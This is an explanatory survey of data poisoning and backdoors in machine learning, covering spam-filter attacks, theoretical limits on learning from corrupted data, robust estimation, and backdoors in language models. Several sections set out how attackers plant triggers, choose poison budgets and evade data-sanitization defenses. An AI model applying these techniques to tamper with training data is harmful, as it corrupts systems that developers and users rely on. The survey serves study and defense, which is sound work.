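# Can machine learning be made resilient to data poisoning, and are more complex models harder to manipulate?

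## What poisoning is, and what resilience and complexity mean

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates a machine-learning model by adding, removing or altering examples in its training data. The developer unknowingly trains on the tampered data, and the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, and from evasion, in which the attacker crafts inputs that fool a model after it has been trained.

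Since the mid-2000s, researchers have asked whether a learning algorithm can withstand data poisoning, ideally with proof, and whether more complex models are easier or harder for an attacker to manipulate. In this literature, "resilient" has at least three meanings and "complex" at least four, and a result that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

### How data shapes a model

To train a model is to choose, from a large family of possible functions, the one that best fits a set of examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard formulation. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) lies from the answer y in the training set, and the algorithm picks the f that makes the total as small as possible:

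minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all f in the family F

Every example contributes one term to this sum, so whoever supplies an example determines part of the quantity that training minimises. Nothing in the formula distinguishes an honest example from a planted one. The method also assumes that future data will resemble the training data, which statisticians call stationarity, and a poisoner deliberately breaks that assumption.

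Poisoning can distort even a model that consists of a single number. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity from ten reports. Nine honest sources report 10, and an attacker reports 1,000. The attacker's value raises the mean from 10 to (9 × 10 + 1,000) / 10 = 109, but the median, the middle of the sorted list, stays at 10.

The mean and the median are both fitted models in the sense above. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Squaring gives faraway points much more weight, so a single planted value can move the mean anywhere. With nine honest values of 10, an attacker can make the mean a million by planting 9,999,910. Under absolute distance, planting a million affects the median no more than planting 11, so the attacker's influence depends on how many values they plant. Eight planted values leave the median at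 10, and a ninth moves it.

The median protects against false values, but it also discards the value of 1,000 if that value records a rare but real event. This protection is much harder to achieve when each data point has thousands of coordinates, a problem known as high-dimensional robust estimation.

### Spam filters and the first general theory

Spam filters gave attackers an early chance to poison training data, because spammers write some of the mail the filters train on. A typical filter of the period counted how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, used the counts to score each word, and combined the scores of the words in a new message. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and added 100 words, drawn at random from the thousand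 most common in English, to the body of each spam message. Everyday words then counted as evidence of spam, and the filter's precision, the share of messages labelled as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. The filter still caught all the spam, but it also mislabelled far more legitimate mail.

Stern and colleagues doubted that the attack would do much damage in practice. They expected its effect on an existing filter to be inversely proportional to the amount of clean mail the filter had already seen. Experiments on language models have since cast doubt on claims that an attack's effect depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean data. In 2006, two years after Stern's paper, Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* distinguished attacks meant to get spam delivered from attacks that make filters treat innocent words as signs of spam.

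In the same year Barreno and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, put the question for machine learning as a whole. They distinguished attacks that influence training from attacks that only probe a finished system, narrow aims from broad ones, and attacks that let an intrusion through from attacks that make the system useless. Among their proposed defences was regularisation, a standard statistical technique that adds a penalty for complicated solutions:

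minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

Here J(f) grows with the complexity of f, and λ sets the weight of that complexity relative to fit. Barreno and colleagues suggested that the penalty would smooth the solution, "removing complexity that an adversary might exploit in attacks". They also noted that a learner tied more tightly to prior assumptions adapts less to legitimate data. They called their work on defences speculative and did not test it experimentally, so the idea that simpler models are safer began in this literature as a conjecture.

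If anything, their one exact analysis points the other way. It covers an anomaly detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of past data, flags whatever falls outside, and retrains on every point it accepts. An attacker who wants an intrusion to pass places points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the goal, waits for the centre to shift, and repeats. If the detector starts with N honest points and the attacker supplies everything afterwards, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) planted points. With N = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes at least 1,718 points and a shift of three radii about 19,000. This learner is among the simplest, which let the group calculate how many points an attacker needs, but a patient attacker could still supply them.

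Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, from the same circle of researchers, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they added 101 messages, each containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. All the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam. NIST considers a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms the first known poisoning attack, but the experiment by Stern and colleagues is two years older.

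### Goals, powers and budget

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort attackers by three goals:

- General damage: the attacker raises the model's error across the board. The attack by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes is of this kind. Developers can usually detect the damage, as NIST points out, because ordinary accuracy figures fall.
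- Error on one target: the attacker changes the answer for particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a client's filter to swallow a competitor's bid. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of trials.
- A backdoor: the attacker teaches the model to link a chosen feature, the trigger, with a chosen behaviour. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so accuracy on clean data gives no warning. The attacker also needs some way to put the trigger into the input later.

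Attackers can make an image classifier give wrong labels, but they can plant a wider range of behaviours in a language model because it produces text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that slant summaries towards an opinion or bias answers about a politician.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. An attacker may be able to insert new examples, delete existing ones, or change the labels without changing the content. Where experts or software assign the labels, the attacker may be able to alter only the content, and only slightly enough that the correct label still fits. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. Almost all the work that Fendley and colleagues reviewed concerns insertion or substitution, and they describe deletion as understudied. Analysts often assume the attacker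 has full knowledge of the data and the algorithm, so that they can examine the worst case.

The budget is the limit on how much the attacker can change. Researchers state it either as a poison rate, the share of the training data the attacker controls, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples. The poison rate depends on the unit counted. In the SpamBayes experiments, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the mail but contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages.

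The poisoning rate also depends on which examples are counted in the total. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. The training set had 4,500 such examples out of 24,500, so the attack took 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set.

The danger to large models looks different depending on whether poison is measured as a percentage of the training data or as a number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, 0.1% in one case. Developers train larger models on more text, by a common rule about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each parameter. The poisoned documents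 in the study average 1,680 tokens, so a rate of 0.1% means roughly 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 155,000 for one with 13 billion. If attacks needed a fixed rate, which has to be tested by experiment, large models would be safe from anyone who could not publish that many documents.

### Three meanings of "resilient"

In one sense, a learner is resilient if its average error stays below a bound whatever the attacker does within the budget. Barreno and colleagues cite an early limit of this type from Kearns and Li. A learner that must keep its error below ε can in general tolerate an attacker who controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training points, or about 9% of them if the permitted error is 10%. But a low average error can hide errors concentrated on one target. A filter that loses 1% of all mail meets a 1% bound even if that 1% is every message from one sender,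 which is what a targeted attacker wants.

A certificate is a proof that a model would have given the same answer for a single prediction under every attack up to a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For example, if nine honest reports each give the value 10, their median stays at 10 whatever eight other reports are added, but this guarantee does not cover a ninth addition. A certificate does not show that the answer is correct, so if the nine original reports were all mistaken in the same way, the wrong answer would have the same guarantee.

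Most defences are resilient only in the sense that they have survived the attacks tried on them. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides them into those that filter the data before training, those that limit the influence of suspicious examples during training, and those that search the finished model for signs of tampering. Nelson and colleagues built an early filter that tested how each message affected accuracy on a small sample of other mail and rejected messages that clearly reduced it. In preliminary tests, it caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and flagged no innocent ones. It could not detect messages aimed at a single future email, because that email was not in the sample. NIST sees the same weakness across the field, where developers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

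### Four meanings of "complex"

The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is the easiest measure of complexity to report and the one most experiments vary.

Capacity is how many different patterns a class of models can fit, including arbitrary ones. Researchers can measure it by training a model on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculating how much of the data the model has stored. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. The same kind of test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits for another family of transformers, the standard design for language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured stored facts rather than random data and reports 2 bits per parameter, which dropped to 0.7 when the researchers stored each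 parameter in 4 bits. These figures are not directly comparable because the stored content differed, but they show that models with the same number of parameters can have very different capacities. Capacity matters for poisoning because a planted association is one more arbitrary pattern for the model to fit. Theorems on capacity make that intuition precise in restricted settings.

A third sense of complexity is capability, which matters for poisoning because of data efficiency, or how few examples a model needs to learn something correctly. Souly and colleagues note that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. A more efficient model needs less clean data to learn what is true, but it may also need less poisoned data to learn what the attacker wants.

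The fourth sense applies to the training process. A developer usually trains a language model in stages: pretraining on text from the web, then fine-tuning on sample answers, and often further training on human judgements of which answer is better. The data for each stage comes from different sources. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that anyone can put text on the web, whereas poisoning the later stages requires access to some part of the pipeline. That access may not be hard to get. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, and have difficulty vetting it.

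The four tend to rise together in commercial models. A company that trains a bigger model generally also trains it on more text, so comparing a small product with a large one cannot isolate the effect of size.

### What "harder to manipulate" can mean

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. For a backdoor, this rate means little without the same figure for inputs that lack the trigger, because a model that always misbehaves would also score 100%. An experimenter can compare two models' success rates at the same poison rate or the same number of poisoned examples, or measure how much poison each model needs before the attack works.

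These comparisons can rank the same two models differently. For example, a small model might be trained on 1 million documents and a large one on 20 million. Under one hypothetical rule, an attack works once 250 documents are poisoned, whatever the size of the training set, while under another it works once 0.025% of the training documents are poisoned.

| Comparison | If 250 documents suffice | If 0.025% of documents suffice |
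|---|---|---|
| Equal count: 250 documents in each | Attack works on both | Attack works on the small model only |
| Equal rate: 0.0025%, or 25 and 500 documents | Attack works on the large model only | Attack fails on both |
| Poison needed | 250 documents for each | 250 for the small model, 5,000 for the large |

Under the first law, the large model looks weaker when the poisoning rate is equal and no different when the number of poisoned documents is equal. Both comparisons are valid, but they suit different attackers. Someone who controls a handful of web pages can poison a fixed number of documents, however large the dataset grows. A contractor who labels one example in fifty can poison a fixed share, so the number grows with the dataset.

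Persistence, the last measure, is the attack success rate that remains after a later change to the model, such as further training on clean data. It need not track the other measures, and it may not even give a single ranking of backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor in one model using different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor worked almost perfectly in every version at first. During clean training, one version's attack success rate fell faster than another's but was higher after 3,000 steps.

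A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and found that later training on clean human preference data brought its success rate close to zero. In a separate run, they started from the same fine-tuned model, with its backdoor still active, and trained it on preference data that was 5% poisoned instead of clean. This time the backdoor worked at the end of training, although the same 5% had little effect on a model without the earlier backdoor. They conclude that preference training deactivates such a backdoor without eliminating it. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a success rate near zero after clean preference training does not predict the result when the preference data is poisoned too.

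## Proofs about learning from partly corrupted data

Theorists have proved limits on how well any learning algorithm can perform when some of its training data is corrupted. They have also proved that particular algorithms guarantee a certain level of performance against any attacker who can corrupt only a given amount of the data. Most of these results concern an average, such as a model's error rate over future inputs or the distance between an estimate and the true value.

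### A limit for every learner

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studies a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. Each example is honest with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an attacker supplies whatever example they like, knowing the correct rule and the learner's internal state and having unlimited computing power. The learner must find a rule whose error on honest data stays below ε, however the honest data are distributed. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can do this once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is 1/11 for an error of 10%, even with more data or computing time.

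The proof sets up two situations in which the learner sees the same data but needs to give different answers. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a version that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose 90% of a user's mail is plainly legitimate and the other 10% is one newsletter. Under rule A the newsletter is legitimate, and under rule B it is spam. A filter that gets the newsletter wrong has an error of 10%, so it misses the target of staying below 10%. Now take 1,100 training messages, 100 of them from the attacker:

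- If rule A is correct, the honest messages include 100 newsletters labelled legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 labelled spam.
- If rule B is correct, the honest messages include 100 newsletters labelled spam, and the attacker adds 100 labelled legitimate.

In either case the learner sees 900 ordinary messages, 100 newsletters labelled legitimate and 100 newsletters labelled spam. An algorithm that picks the right rule in one case therefore picks the wrong rule in the other, and a larger sample doesn't help because the attacker can create the same tie in it. The attacker supplies 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 1/11. Attackers with a larger share can create the same tie by making their extra examples honest.

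Kearns and Li also proved that learning is possible somewhat below the limit. If η is less than ε/4, or 2.5% in this example, any rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with a large enough sample has an error below ε, though finding such a rule may take impractically long. Closer to the limit, the learner needs far more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when the malicious rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. For an error of 10%, the first term is 1,000 when Δ is one percentage point and 100,000 when Δ is a tenth of a point.

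A learner that sees only one kind of example, such as only spam, tolerates much less corruption. For rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no features to hold at once, Kearns and Li showed that the limit is below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a permitted error ε of 10%, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the examples can defeat any such learner.

### Random mistakes and chosen targets

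Random mistakes do much less harm than the same number of malicious ones. If each label flips independently with probability η, a rule whose true error is R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + R(1 − 2η)

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 34%. The more accurate rule still scores better, so a learner with enough data can identify it at any noise rate below 50%. Diochnos derives a bound in which noise multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 30%, this factor is 6.25. An attacker changes the ranking of the rules by concentrating the errors on one kind of input.

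In Kearns and Li's model, chance determines which examples the attacker may corrupt. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for attackers who choose their targets within a fixed budget. The closest theoretical model to this is nasty noise, in which the attacker sees the whole honest dataset before deciding what to change. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the lowest error a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η) when chance picks the examples and 2η when the attacker does. The newsletter example shows why, since an attacker who can pick targets among 1,000 honest messages can create the tie by relabeling 50 of the 100 newsletters, which is 5% of the data. Rules that decide partly at random can achieve lower error.

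The figures also don't account for computing time. Blanc and colleagues studied algorithms that must finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time. If the algorithm must cope with every possible distribution of honest data, letting the attacker choose which examples to corrupt makes little difference. Whatever one algorithm can learn efficiently under malicious noise, another can learn efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate, with somewhat higher error. If the honest data always follow one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, there are learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can solve under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. This second result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Much of modern cryptography relies on the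 same assumption.

### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

Kearns and Li allowed the honest data to follow any distribution, including one built to defeat the learner. Algorithms can give stronger guarantees when the honest data are known to be well behaved. The simplest case is estimating a mean.

Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each of d coordinates, and an attacker inspects the sample and replaces a share ε of it. In one dimension, the median estimates the center with an error of about ε. Taking the median separately in every coordinate leaves an error of about ε in each, and by Pythagoras's theorem the total error can reach about ε√d. With 10% of the data poisoned and 10,000 coordinates, the total is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can have an equally large error. The Tukey median, which combines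 the medians along all directions, keeps the error near ε but is NP-hard to compute in general.

Deleting suspicious points one by one does not solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, an honest point typically lies about 100 units from the mean, because small deviations in every coordinate add up. An attacker can place 10% of the points at the same distance, all in one direction. None of them is unusually far from the mean, but together they move it by 10 units.

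Two groups found efficient solutions in 2016: Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. Planted points can move the mean a long way only if they pull in roughly the same direction, and that inflates the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points lie on average δ/ε from the true mean along the direction of the shift. They therefore add at least

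ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance, measured around the true mean. For the shift of 10 above, this comes to 1,000, against a normal value of 1. A shift of 1 would still add 10. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.1, which an algorithm might miss, but missing it does little harm.

The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, known as filtering, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the data and the direction in which the data vary most.
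2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies along that direction and remove the points that are further out than honest data would plausibly be.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining points.

In their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) prove that more than two thirds of the points removed in each round are planted, so the data get cleaner until the procedure stops. Filtering loses some genuine points and keeps some planted ones, but the planted points that survive cannot move the mean far. The final error is of order ε√log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of poisoned data, and does not depend on the number of dimensions. With 10% of the data poisoned, that is about 0.15, ignoring a constant factor, whereas the coordinate-wise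 median could be off by 10.

Lai and colleagues instead use the ordinary mean in the half of the directions where the variance is small, then repeat the procedure on the other half. Their error has an extra factor of √log d, where d is the number of dimensions. From 100 to 10,000 dimensions, √log d grows about 1.4-fold, while √d grows tenfold.

These guarantees depend on assumptions about the honest data. The error of ε√log(1/ε) requires a known variance, few extreme values and a sample of order d/ε². If we know only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error rises to order σ√ε, or about 0.32 for 10% poison when σ is 1. Some assumption is unavoidable. For example, a few very rich people may account for most of a population's average wealth, and an attacker who deletes them from the sample changes the answer without leaving evidence. More data does not reduce the error to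 zero, even for bell curves, because an attacker can add points to two bell curves whose means are about ε apart so that the mixtures are identical, much as in the newsletter example.

When Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) implemented the first version of filtering directly in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, it often removed no outliers. They added a search that adjusts the threshold until the filter discards roughly a share ε of the points, so the user needs a fair idea of how much of the data is poisoned. They tested the tuned filter on artificial data with 10% corruption in 100 to 400 dimensions, using 1,000 samples per dimension. Its error almost matched that of the mean of the uncorrupted points, while the errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the dimension.

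The same group also added noise points to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In the clean data, the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. The noise destroyed the map and filtering largely restored it, but the filter also removed real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it reasonable for any robust method to treat them as outliers. Excluding such small groups would be a serious fault in a model meant to serve everyone in its training data.

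### From means to trained models

Training a model also involves estimating means. For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on that example. It then averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the parameters. Poisoned examples influence the model through this average, so a developer can limit their influence by replacing it with a robust estimate of the mean at every step.

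Diakonikolas and Kane explain that this lets training reach a point where the true average gradient is at most of order √ε, provided the gradients of honest examples have bounded variance at every setting of the parameters. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), such a point is close to the best solution. In linear regression, with some further conditions on the inputs, the fitted coefficients are within order √ε of the true ones.

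Robust averaging at every step is slow. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead runs ordinary training until it settles, removes examples whose gradients are extreme in the direction of greatest variation, and trains again. On a spam dataset with 1% corruption, its test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences tested, but still more than double the 3% error on clean data. On a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without corruption.

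### Outlier removal and its failures

Many developers use a simpler defence: they discard unusual examples once, then train as normal. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker can still do. Call the region of examples that pass the outlier check F, and suppose the attacker adds planted examples equal to a share ε of the clean ones, all inside F. Then the trained model satisfies, for any other model θ of the same type:

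average clean loss of the trained model ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (the largest loss of θ anywhere in F)

This holds because training minimizes the total loss on clean and planted data together, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the total for θ. The planted points add at most their share times the worst loss in F to the total for θ. The left-hand side leaves out the planted points, which can only lower the total because losses are never negative. The defender searches for a θ that makes the right-hand side small, and the result covers every attack that gets past the check.

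Steinhardt and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss for new inputs by assuming that the dataset is large enough for training and test results to agree and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. Their method also produces an attack that often comes close to the bound, which suggests that the bound is not overly pessimistic. The same kind of defence can be adequate on one dataset and fail on another. Two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, proved resilient under a simple outlier check. But on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

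The following year, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented attacks against a wider range of data-cleaning methods. Depending on the method, cleaning discards examples that lie far from their neighbours, that the model fits badly, or that do not match the main patterns of variation in the data. The attacks place poisoned examples close together, so that they make one another look normal, and choose them to do the most damage possible without being discarded.

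| Dataset | Test error before | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam detection) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12% | 29% |

The same cleaning methods stopped older attacks that took no account of them.

The damage is also far greater than the Kearns and Li limit requires. Planted data equal to 3% of the clean data can force an error of only about 3% on a learner with unlimited computing power. Koh and colleagues point to the cause in a footnote. If a learner chose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the combined data, its error on the clean data would be at most 3 percentage points above the best rule's, because each planted point can add at most one mistake. On IMDB that would mean an error of roughly 15% instead of 29%. But finding that rule is intractable in general, so practical algorithms minimise smoother losses, under which one badly fitted example can count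 as much as many ordinary mistakes. A few planted points can therefore distort the result, as a single value of 1,000 can distort a mean.

Filtering on gradients avoids part of the problem because it measures each example's effect on the parameters. That effect can be large even if the example looks normal, or absent if it looks strange. The guarantee still requires the gradients of honest examples to have bounded variance, and real datasets may not meet that condition.

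### Removing backdoors without detecting them

None of these bounds on average error protects against backdoors, because the attacker's trigger almost never appears in honest data.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if one-way functions exist, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model's inputs and outputs will find. Nobody has proved or disproved that one-way functions exist.

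A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. In a simplified case, the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, so f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for every r. To get the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random r, asks the suspect model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own looks random, so it no longer contains the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, at least 98% of such pairs give the right answer, and the median over many pairs is reliable. The attacker could defeat this only by making the model wrong on a large share of ordinary inputs, which would noticeably lower its accuracy.

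Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this type when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of numerical inputs. Here the defender corrects the model's answers one input at a time. For inputs made of bits, they also show how to build an entire clean model when the correct answers depend mainly on a few parities. A parity records whether an odd number of chosen bits equal 1. The defender only needs to query the suspect model, without inspecting its parameters.

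The conditions restrict only the correct answers, so the model can be a neural network of any size. A more complex model is therefore no harder to clean, as long as the task is simple. Nobody has shown that the correct answers for recognising objects in photographs or answering questions in English come close to fitting any of these patterns.

### What remains open for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so a small gradient does not mean that training has found a good model, let alone one without a backdoor. A network that has learned both its normal task and a planted response may have a gradient near zero on clean data, because clean data never trigger the planted response. Robust averaging could keep the network from learning that response from the poisoned data, but the guarantee does not cover this.

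The theorems also require more data than developers have. With bounded variance, robust estimation requires on the order of d/ε samples, where d is now the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters and a poison rate of 1%, that is about 100 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, such a model trains on 20 billion tokens, which is too few even if every token counts as a separate sample. The requirement grows as the poison rate falls, reaching a trillion samples at 0.1%.

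Text from the web also doesn't look much like a bell curve. It contains rare languages, specialist subjects and unusual styles, and a filter can't determine from rarity alone whether data is legitimate, as the genetic data from Turkey showed. Filtering also requires an estimate of the share of data an attacker controls, and developers rarely know that share. For these reasons, researchers who want guarantees for trained networks have largely turned to bounds they can compute for a particular model, such as certificates for individual predictions.

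## Proofs about model size, and tests on small models

In Kearns and Li's main result, a class of models with more capacity needs more training data, but the share of corrupted data that defeats it stays the same. Capacity matters more when the attacker wants to change one particular prediction or plant a backdoor. Theorists have proved that extra capacity can help the attacker do both, although their proofs cover simple models or worst-case data. Other researchers instead relate resilience to the number of clean examples a learner needs, which does not always grow with the size of the model.

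### Attacks on a single prediction

These proofs usually measure capacity by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. For example, some spam filters give each message a single score and call it spam if the score exceeds a threshold. One message can get either label, depending on the threshold. But given two messages, no threshold makes the lower-scoring one spam and the higher-scoring one legitimate, so the VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold and may use negative weights, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features.

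Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who sees the whole training set and also knows which input the finished model will face. The attacker may replace a share η of the examples. The learner does not know which input is the target. If some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of the order of

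η × d

where d is the VC dimension.

An example shows where the d comes from. Suppose an attacker can replace 0.1% of 100,000 training examples, or 100. The data consist of one very common input and 100 rare ones that each appear about 50 times, and the models can label these 101 inputs in any combination. An attacker who knows which rare input will be tested can relabel all 50 copies of it. The labels of the other inputs give no information about this one, so the learner can do no better than guess. The rare inputs make up 5% of the data, and guessing gets half of them wrong, so the error is about 2.5%. With only ten rare inputs of the same frequency, the error would be about 0.25%.

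The attacker gains this power by knowing the target. An attacker who had to choose before the test input was drawn could relabel only two of the rare inputs, or 0.1% of the data. The attack depends just as much on the flexibility of the models. If every model in the class had to give all the rare inputs the same label, the attacker would have to outweigh 5,000 clean examples with 100 mislabeled ones.

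To show that a learner can achieve an error of this order, Hanneke and colleagues split the data into groups, train a separate model on each group and have the models vote. In the example, this gives 700 groups of about 143 examples, and 100 replacements could spoil at most a seventh of the groups. This method guarantees an error of at most 42ηd, while the lower limit, for a distribution built to be difficult, is ηd/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller). For a linear classifier with two features and a poison rate of 0.1%, the guarantee is 12.6% and the lower limit is about 0.01%. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to tighten these constants, so the result is more useful for seeing how the error scales than for estimating its size. If the final model must itself be a linear classifier instead of a vote, the guarantee weakens to 20ηd³, and nobody knows whether it has to weaken that much.

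The guarantee doesn't rule out any error rate for large neural networks, because they can often fit arbitrary labels to their entire training set. That makes d at least the number of training examples, so a single poisoned example makes ηd at least 1 and the error bound 100%. But the lower limit doesn't show that these networks fail on real data, because it relies on many rare inputs with unrelated labels. Real data contain some inputs like this, such as facts about obscure people, but also much material that follows general patterns.

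If no model fits the clean data perfectly, poisoning a small fraction of the data can greatly increase a learner's errors. Suppose a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin from a million earlier tosses. Without poisoning, any prediction is wrong half the time. The number of heads will usually be within 1,000 of half a million, so an attacker who knows the next toss can nearly always make the majority result differ from it by altering 1,000 earlier tosses, or 0.1% of the data. A learner that predicts the majority result is then wrong about 98% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every learner that doesn't use randomness has a weakness of this kind.

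Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that randomness removes it. In the coin example, the learner can pick 1,000 tosses at random and follow their majority. On average only one of the 1,000 is poisoned, and one toss rarely changes the result. For general classes, the smallest achievable increase in error is on the order of √(ηd), up to logarithmic factors, so a class with 100 times the VC dimension has about ten times the extra error. The extra error grows more slowly with d than it does under perfect fit, but it is larger when ηd is below 1, because √(ηd) is then larger than ηd. For example, when ηd is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01.

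### Backdoors need spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a class of models contains one that can follow the correct rule on clean inputs and the attacker's rule on triggered ones. They define the memorisation capacity of a class as the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs with the following property. However one assigns a label to each set, some model in the class

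- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with the correct rule on clean data with probability 1.

This number measures the capacity left over after the model has learned its task. It can be as low as zero and never exceeds the VC dimension.

Linear classifiers with unused features have plenty of memorisation capacity. A spam filter might have 1,000 features, 100 of which never occur in the clean training data. The clean data don't constrain the weights of those 100 features, so the filter's memorisation capacity is at least 100. An attacker can add one of the unused features to some spam messages and label them legitimate. The filter then learns to treat that feature as strong evidence of legitimate mail, while its behaviour on ordinary messages stays the same. If the clean data use only a small fraction of the features, a random pattern will probably work as a trigger,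 so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

Now suppose that inputs can fall in any part of a solid ball, and that the models are flat boundaries through its centre. Even a slight tilt of the boundary changes the labels in two thin wedges, and some clean inputs fall in those wedges. No other model in the class therefore agrees with the correct rule on all the clean data, so the memorisation capacity is zero. The capacity is zero whether the ball has three dimensions or a million, although the VC dimension grows with the number of dimensions. A large class can therefore have no room for a backdoor if the clean data determine every part of the model.

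Even when the data cover every possible input, a model may still be able to learn exceptions to the correct rule. Manoj and Blum give the example of models that divide a line into intervals with alternating labels. If the correct rule switches label twice and a model can switch up to ten times, the model can use the spare switches to fit at least four exceptions at isolated points, where clean data have no chance of falling.

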